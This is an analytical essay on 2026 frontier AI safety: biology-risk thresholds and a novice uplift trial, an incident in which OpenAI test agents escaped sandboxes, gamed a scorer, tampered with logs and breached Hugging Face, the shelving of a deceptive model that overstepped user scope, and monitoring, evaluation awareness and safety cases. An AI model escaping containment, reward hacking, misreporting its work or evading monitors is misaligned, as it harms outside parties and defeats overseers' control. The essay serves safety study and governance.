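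In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of Anthropic's exercises in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model again overestimated how new its ideas were.

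Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what result would have changed it. The graders' estimates do not show this. They averaged 72.5 working days for Mythos 5, nearly five times the figure for the stronger Mythos 5.2, because the exercises were different. Anthropic could make these numbers more useful by repeating the same exercise with each model and stating beforehand which result would count as reaching CB-2.

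### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet without AI tools. The 77 in the second could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

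Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Staff taught safety but not technique, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

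The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86 per cent. However, they had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight.

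The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to use, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

These results are a reason to be careful about relying on written tests, because a model can answer virology questions better than experts and still be of limited use to a beginner in a laboratory.

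### What the trial could have missed

The researchers planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. The actual success rates were far lower, so the trial had little chance of detecting even a large effect.

If access to models doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the researchers' statistical test, with 76 or 77 people in each group, would show a significant difference only about 29 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues give a similar figure, about 36 per cent, for a doubling of the odds, which is nearly the same as a doubling of the success rate when success is rare.

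The trial included Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic first turned on ASL-3 protections in 2025, without proof that they were needed. Its main result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase, so it does not show that the protections were unnecessary.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks. A real attacker would have to find equipment and materials and carry out the whole process. But an attacker might also be better at prompting than the participants, have more than eight weeks, or use a newer model with specialised biology tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

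Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only part of the danger. In Anterola and colleagues' expected-harm formula, a trial with novices helps estimate only the chance that an attempt succeeds, and only for CB-1. It cannot show whether AI would encourage more people to try, and it provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns expert teams.

### What precaution costs

Most people who ask an AI model about dangerous biology have a good reason. When Fable 5 came out in June, Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the weaker model. Anthropic had made the classifiers broad so it could launch sooner, and promised to make them more precise later.

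In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 per cent but continued to bar areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If both reductions applied to similar requests, about 9 of every 100 original blocks would remain (0.15 × 0.6).

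Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks stopped legitimate work without making anyone safer. Outsiders cannot confirm this from a fall in the number of blocks alone, because they would also need to know how many dangerous requests get through.

Some false alarms are unavoidable because attackers are rare. Suppose that 10 out of a million biology requests come from someone planning an attack. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly blocks only 1 per cent of the others would stop nine or ten dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

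The harmless requests would often come from people working on vaccines, antidotes or outbreaks, because their questions most resemble an attacker's. To give such researchers access, Anthropic invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos through a recently expanded verification programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This helps established laboratories more than it helps students or independent researchers, much as vetting for cyber tools favours large organisations.

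### What waiting for proof costs

The alternative is to leave models unrestricted until someone shows they are dangerous. The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how long that evidence could take to produce. It began in late June 2025, and the paper came out nearly eight months later, in February 2026. Before the last session, two of the three companies had released new models, which the researchers added partway through.

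Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A similar trial that started on the day Fable 5 came out would not produce results until early 2027, when Fable 5 would be two versions out of date. If the results showed real danger, the public would already have had access to the model for months.

A null result also becomes less useful over time, because the next model may be better at the tasks that held novices back. A positive result stays relevant for longer, since a stronger model is unlikely to help less. A developer that waits for proof of danger would therefore learn of it late and could be wrongly reassured in the meantime.

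### Who should have to prove what

The developer should bear the burden of proof when it first releases a more capable model to the public. It has the unrestricted model, the results of its own tests and the money to run more. It also chooses the release date and earns the revenue, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a mistake.

One fair objection is that nobody can prove a model harmless. If the developer has to rule out every danger, the restrictions will never end, and they will hinder researchers who had no say in them. This burden of proof is therefore reasonable only if the developer states in advance what evidence would be enough. Anthropic's default for CB-1 does not yet meet that condition.

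The developer should not be the only judge of the evidence. Outside organisations helped Anthropic design and run its biology tests, but the company made the final decision about the thresholds. An independent group could review the unpublished results without revealing anything dangerous.

A useful standard for CB-1 would be a limit on uplift, such as showing that a model less than doubles a novice's chance of success. Meeting it would require a larger trial than the one by Hong and colleagues, or better-chosen tasks. If models made no difference and 6.6 per cent of people succeeded in both groups, each group would need about 460 people for an 80 per cent chance that the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval would fall below a doubling. If 30 per cent succeeded, about 76 people in each group would be enough. Researchers could therefore learn much more from a trial of the same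 size by giving people more time or measuring progress on intermediate steps, provided those steps still matter for the danger.

The trial would have to use current models without their safeguards and include people skilled at prompting them. Developers could start it before release and keep precautions in place until the results arrive. They could also share the cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of two funders of the trial by Hong and colleagues, though neither funder had authority over its design.

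Narrowing a filter requires less evidence than removing the CB-1 label. The developer has to show that the narrower filter still catches dangerous requests, which it can test in days with expert attackers and a fixed set of prompts. It can also restore the old filter quickly if it finds a problem. The developer should relax security for the weights last, because it cannot take back a stolen copy.

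## The Hugging Face incident: duties during training and testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Content filters, user vetting and limited release restrict what customers can do with a model, so they did not protect Hugging Face during a test in which OpenAI was the only user.

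### Two months of warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran the test in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep the agents away from the internet and OpenAI's other systems. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards because the test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. OpenAI was therefore relying mainly on the sandboxes for protection, and they failed to isolate the agents.

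In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the behaviour back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to finish it, and tried but failed to get onto the internet. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and left their own, and the notes grew into a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

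By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed activity on the board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on the research network. They traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

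A day later, agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, where they accessed some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

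In a post summarising the report, OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. It also accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Monitoring produced an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but people decided to let the run continue.

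### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a short summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

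More than half of the agents on the board joined in, so one faulty copy of a model cannot explain the attack. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes the reasoning of one agent that refused to take part because it judged another agent's uploads to be malicious.

Early accounts, including Fortune's (2026) in July, said the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. The investigators concluded that a different goal best explains the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer, the program that marks each attempt, worked. Greenblatt writes that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent several days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and also tried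 to tamper with logs.

The investigators' finding suggests a wider problem than agents seeking the answers, so storing the answers more securely may not be enough to prevent a repeat. In reinforcement learning, a computer often does the marking, and a model may learn to pass by fooling it. OpenAI acknowledges that this behaviour, called reward hacking, is common in both training and evaluations. The first attempts to get around the controls, in May, also happened during training.

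Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The web version from Redwood Research gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Both periods leave out May, when the behaviour began. The investigators also worked from unreliable records. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

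### Why duties at release came too late

Developers' early safety procedures concentrated on release. In 2023, a joint Deployment Safety Board run by OpenAI and Microsoft had to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of capability. OpenAI said at the time that the board did not handle earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework kept much of this emphasis. For models below the Critical level, it requires safeguards before outside release or large-scale internal use, but not before an internal evaluation.

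This made sense when models only answered questions, because a model that few people could use could do little harm. The danger from an agent depends more on what it can access than on who can use it.

A model may also be most dangerous before release. OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. The company's technical report says that the system-level safeguards on its released products would have recognised the July activity as unsafe, but OpenAI was not using them where the attack happened.

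Many frameworks include conditions for halting development, which METR describes as commitments to stop if dangerous capabilities emerge before the developer has protections in place. Under that description, a halt depends on a model's capabilities, so a model that escapes its sandbox while below every capability threshold would not necessarily trigger one.

Testing a model before internal use does not solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, describes a different model built for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

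### Two pauses in training

In August, alongside its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI changed what staff must do when a monitor raises an alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

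In June, the staff on call let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under OpenAI's new rule they would need a reason to continue. Anthropic's default for known biological weapons is similar. OpenAI's rule applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring increases the computing needed to run the covered models by 20 per cent.

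On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused for a second time, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the time to cut its training systems off from the internet and test its defences. It had teams of agents try to break out, and they found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported them to the software's maintainers. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

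When OpenAI announced the restart, it said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out that agents could get online undetected with more effort, or that they could do so easily but be noticed, in which case someone would still have to stop them in time to prevent harm.

There was also some reason to doubt the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

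### Research, internal use and release

On 18 November, OpenAI described four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what it does. OpenAI relies on different layers as a model moves from research to internal deployment and then to outside users.

In research, OpenAI relies most on containment. Its training environments for frontier models have no access to the live internet, and several further barriers separate them from other systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

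OpenAI uses a system called Control Room to stop models during research tasks. The software running a model has to get permission from Control Room before the model can produce more output. Once OpenAI decides to stop a task, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay, which occurs because the software briefly stores each permission. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that if Control Room fails, because of a fault or an attack, every model that depends on it stops until the service returns. OpenAI introduced the system for frontier research first and planned to extend it to its other research within days.

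Control Room is a good design because it does not depend on each research team to build its own off switch. Every task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification. OpenAI has separately proposed requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

Once a model passes its first safety review and moves to internal deployment, isolation offers much less protection, because the model needs access to company systems to be useful. Staff may connect it to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, and OpenAI's code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's alignment, on software that blocks forbidden actions, and on live monitoring, especially for attempts to get around restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places.

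At this stage, a model can still weaken monitoring by misreading an ordinary instruction, without any attempt to deceive. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a user who told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them.

Once the model goes to outside users after the second review, OpenAI no longer chooses its tasks, and some users will try to misuse it. Alignment and monitoring still matter, but safeguards that block misuse and control over accounts become much more important, as they did for Astra. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects stronger evidence of alignment throughout training to slow releases but give the company more confidence in them.

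### Who decides when it is safe to continue

OpenAI makes all these decisions itself. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI's leadership to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with a committee of the board overseeing the process. OpenAI also decides when a pause ends, although each extra day costs it money and delays its work. It chose to resume in October and announced this three weeks later.

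OpenAI's best answer is that its monitoring has measurably improved. When it ran the recorded July activity through its new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the September incident, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports both results. In July, OpenAI did not notice until 11 days after the agents returned to the internet.

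The September result is stronger evidence than the replay of the July attack because it came from a new incident. OpenAI designed the improved system after the July attack, so the replay was a fairly easy test. Neither result shows how many escapes the monitors miss. Estimating that would require staging escapes without the monitoring team's knowledge and counting how many it caught. Outside testers would be well placed to do this, as METR and Redwood Research's pilot review suggests.

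OpenAI also argues that the pause put it at a commercial disadvantage and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers met comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control, and cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. The disadvantage is real, and common rules would reduce it, but they would not help much if each company could still judge its own compliance.

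### Safer tests can be less realistic

Even when isolation works, it limits what a developer can learn about a model's hacking ability in the real world, which includes the internet. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, argues in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that evaluators have to get as close as possible to the real threat. He and others suggest giving some models controlled access to realistic online environments. Irregular has direct experience of the risk, because its own configuration errors let models reach the internet during some evaluations.

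A sealed environment can also cause the behaviour it is meant to contain. The agent of 8 May started looking for a way out because its task referred to online files and its sandbox had no internet connection. Developers that cut off the internet therefore have to remove or rewrite tasks that need it, or they will train models on problems that can be solved only by breaking the rules.

Evaluation awareness adds to the problem. OpenAI reports that, as models improve, they get better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, invented data and obstacles that look like tests. One OpenAI study found, unexpectedly, that models which often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

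OpenAI partly addresses this by building tests from past conversations. It removes identifying details and has a new model continue the conversations while another model imitates the tools' responses. This lets the new model attempt a realistic task without acting on a live system, although OpenAI admits that mistakes in the imitation can reveal to the model that it is being tested. OpenAI also has other agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves.

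A sealed test can lead the developer to underestimate the model, but an open test can hurt people outside it, which is worse because they have not agreed to take part. Sealed tests should therefore be the default. A developer that wants a live connection should have to show why a simulation would not be enough, limit what the agent can reach and have someone ready to stop it.

### How soon outsiders find out

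In Anthropic's own incidents, its model Claude escaped testing and breached three companies, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The time between incident and disclosure varied widely. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude's breaches had happened in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, while OpenAI had described its September incident by the 25th of that month, according to the Press Trust of India.

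| Event | When it happened | When the developer made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | Three to four months from the earliest tests |
| OpenAI agents use the shared service to reach the internet | By 26 May | 26 August, in the technical report | Three months |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | Eight to ten days |
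| OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | 20 September | By 25 September | Up to five days |
| OpenAI resumes frontier training | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack fairly quickly, but Hugging Face had already gone public. OpenAI's delay in disclosing what happened in May did more damage. If Hugging Face had known in early June that OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet and had already used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials, it could have looked for the agents.

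On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports covering the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for reporting safety problems. This is more than OpenAI did before, but the company still decides what to publish, subject to legal requirements.

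Six reports is also a small number compared with the other figures. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). These figures count different things, and Bonta's is an allegation, but they suggest that the public has seen only a small part of the record.

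METR wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts. This is sensible because a developer can warn affected organisations within days, even if it does not yet know why the incident happened.

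The commenter on LessWrong went further and called for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents, with full editorial independence. The commenter thought the law should compel companies that refused, if an incident was sufficiently severe. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, called the July attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

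OpenAI has responded mainly by giving outsiders earlier access. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, whose staff will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objects that assessors have narrow assignments and no access to internal Slack. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

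The terms of publication will matter as much as access. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not just because a result looks bad. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee told Apollo that staff had dismissed an alert like the one of 27 June. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no other evidence, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

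## GPT-6.1 Astra: showing that a model is aligned before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than four weeks earlier. The new version was better at finishing complicated tasks, but in OpenAI's internal tests it was more deceptive and less reliable at staying within the limits users had set.

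Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal why the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization, which means doing only what the user has approved. It would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. The two faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false account of an agent's work may never learn that it did something they hadn't approved.

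Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off that may explain the problem. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. But training a model to push through obstacles may also teach it to push through the ones a user put there on purpose. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline.

OpenAI told the public that the results had got worse but not by how much. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the Journal did not name the two safety evaluations on which the model had done worse. Without the scores or the pass mark, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the model failed narrowly or badly.

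### A duty about behaviour

The older duty in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends on what a model can do, so a developer can avoid extra safeguards by showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability. But OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model used its abilities.

As models improve, fewer developers can argue that their model is incapable of serious harm. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The developer of such a model has to argue that it won't attempt serious harm on its own, or that something would stop it if it did.

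Alignment is harder to show than ability. One completed attack proves that a model has an ability, but a lapse in behaviour proves much less, because every model makes mistakes. The developer has to show that serious lapses are rare across tasks that nobody can list in advance. Suppose a model completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious lapse. At 95 per cent confidence, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If users gave it a million tasks a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 serious lapses every day.

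Developers have to test each version afresh, because good behaviour in one does not guarantee it in the next. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, but GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse at staying within scope.

Anthropic had accepted a form of this duty by 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes its commitment to develop an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The case had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. "Affirmative" means that the case had to give positive reasons to trust the model, not just report that testers found nothing wrong.

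### Testing how a model behaves

The most direct method is to give the model a realistic job and watch what it does. To test scope, an evaluator might let an agent edit one folder, put a file it needs in another, and see whether it asks before going outside the first. To test honesty, the evaluator can compare the agent's account of its work with the log of its actions. The evaluator also has to check that the agent still gets ordinary work done, because a model that asked permission at every step would score perfectly on scope but be useless.

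The developer can learn about real use from these tests only if the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this less certain. It is not misbehaviour, but it can distort the results. In one experimental training run in 2025, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2 per cent of the tests, the developer will measure misbehaviour at 4.9 per cent (0.05 × 0.98). If it recognises 20.6 per cent, the measured rate will be about 4 per cent, an apparent improvement of about a fifth, although the model's behaviour in real use has not changed. If it recognises 90 per cent, the measured rate will be 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true rate.

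The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set specific thresholds that block further progress. This is better than only noting the problem, but the developer still has to measure test awareness correctly, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

On 13 November, Anthropic published a paper about another weakness. According to Business Standard, it argues that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. For example, a user might ask for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question could look harmless, even though the whole conversation reveals a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The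 tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

Long tasks give agents many chances to go wrong in the same way. If an agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of overstepping at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of overstepping at least once in 100 steps is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), even though it would look very safe in a test of one step.

Anthropic's paper also criticises using refusal rates to measure safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but could leave a person in distress without help. Evaluators therefore need to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. This resembles OpenAI's difficulty with laziness and scope, where a developer could improve one score by making the other worse.

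The paper distinguishes tests that observe a model's behaviour from tests that establish what changed it. OpenAI observed that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor. To find out why, it would have to change one part of the training at a time and compare the results, which takes much longer. Until it knows the cause, it can't be confident that a repaired version won't develop the same fault.

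Developers run too many tests for people to mark them all, so they often use AI models as judges. These judges make mistakes. They may favour longer answers or those from models made by the same company, or rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning. On an Anthropic benchmark that asks models to judge proposals for AI safety research, the tested model's judgements matched those of experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Judging research is a different task from judging behaviour, but the result is a good reason for people to check a sample of the marks.

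### Reading the model's reasoning

An agent that deletes the wrong file may have misread its instructions, or it may have been trying to hide an error. The log of its actions could look the same in both cases. The chain of thought can help a developer tell them apart, and sometimes lets the developer see a bad action coming. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI gives the example that a model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes down that intention than if it leaves it out.

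OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with OpenAI's claim that Astra was its most aligned model to date. Both statements can be true, but the first weakens the evidence for the second. When the reasoning is harder to monitor, OpenAI has less evidence that good behaviour in a test comes from good aims. Testers also rely on the chain of thought to detect evaluation awareness, so if monitorability falls, awareness can appear to fall even while it is rising.

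A modest loss of monitorability can nearly double the share of bad actions that a monitor misses. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of bad actions when the model's reasoning reveals them, and 60 per cent when it must rely on the actions alone. If the reasoning reveals 90 per cent of bad actions, the monitor misses 8.5 per cent overall. If the reasoning reveals only 70 per cent, it misses 15.5 per cent.

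A developer can damage monitorability by accident. If training penalizes reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without changing how it acts. OpenAI therefore advises against giving automated graders access to the chain of thought. A developer who follows this advice gives up an easy way to train against bad intentions visible in the chain of thought.

By November, OpenAI was evaluating monitorability during training as well as before deployment, working on better ways to measure it, and studying what affects it. A developer that learns during training that a model is hard to monitor can still change the training, whereas one that learns this just before release has to either delay the release or release a model it can't monitor well. OpenAI has also proposed making monitorability one condition for passing an industry-wide capability limit.

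Some kinds of monitoring depend less on what the model writes. Help Net Security describes classifiers that inspect the activity inside OpenAI's models as they produce each token. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. In October, OpenAI described testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents tried to evade or disable the monitors. These methods add useful evidence, but a classifier trained on known kinds of misbehaviour may miss a new kind.

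### The parts of a safety case

Since no one method is reliable enough, a developer needs some way of putting the results together. A safety case does this with four parts:

- The claim states what is safe, for what use and to what degree.
- The evidence consists of test results, records and other facts.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- The assumptions are what has to be true for the argument to work, although the developer has not proved it.

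People often leave out the part of a safety case that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published outline that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyber attack. A low score on a hacking test does not establish such a claim by itself. The developer also has to explain why the test covers the relevant attacks and why the testers could not have got better performance from the model.

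The UK's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI developers, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI published its own guidelines on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted.

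The guidelines cover three technical safeguards: alignment, containment and monitoring. To improve alignment, developers should review training tasks and penalise models that exploit flaws in them. They should also store agents' records in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust them after an incident.

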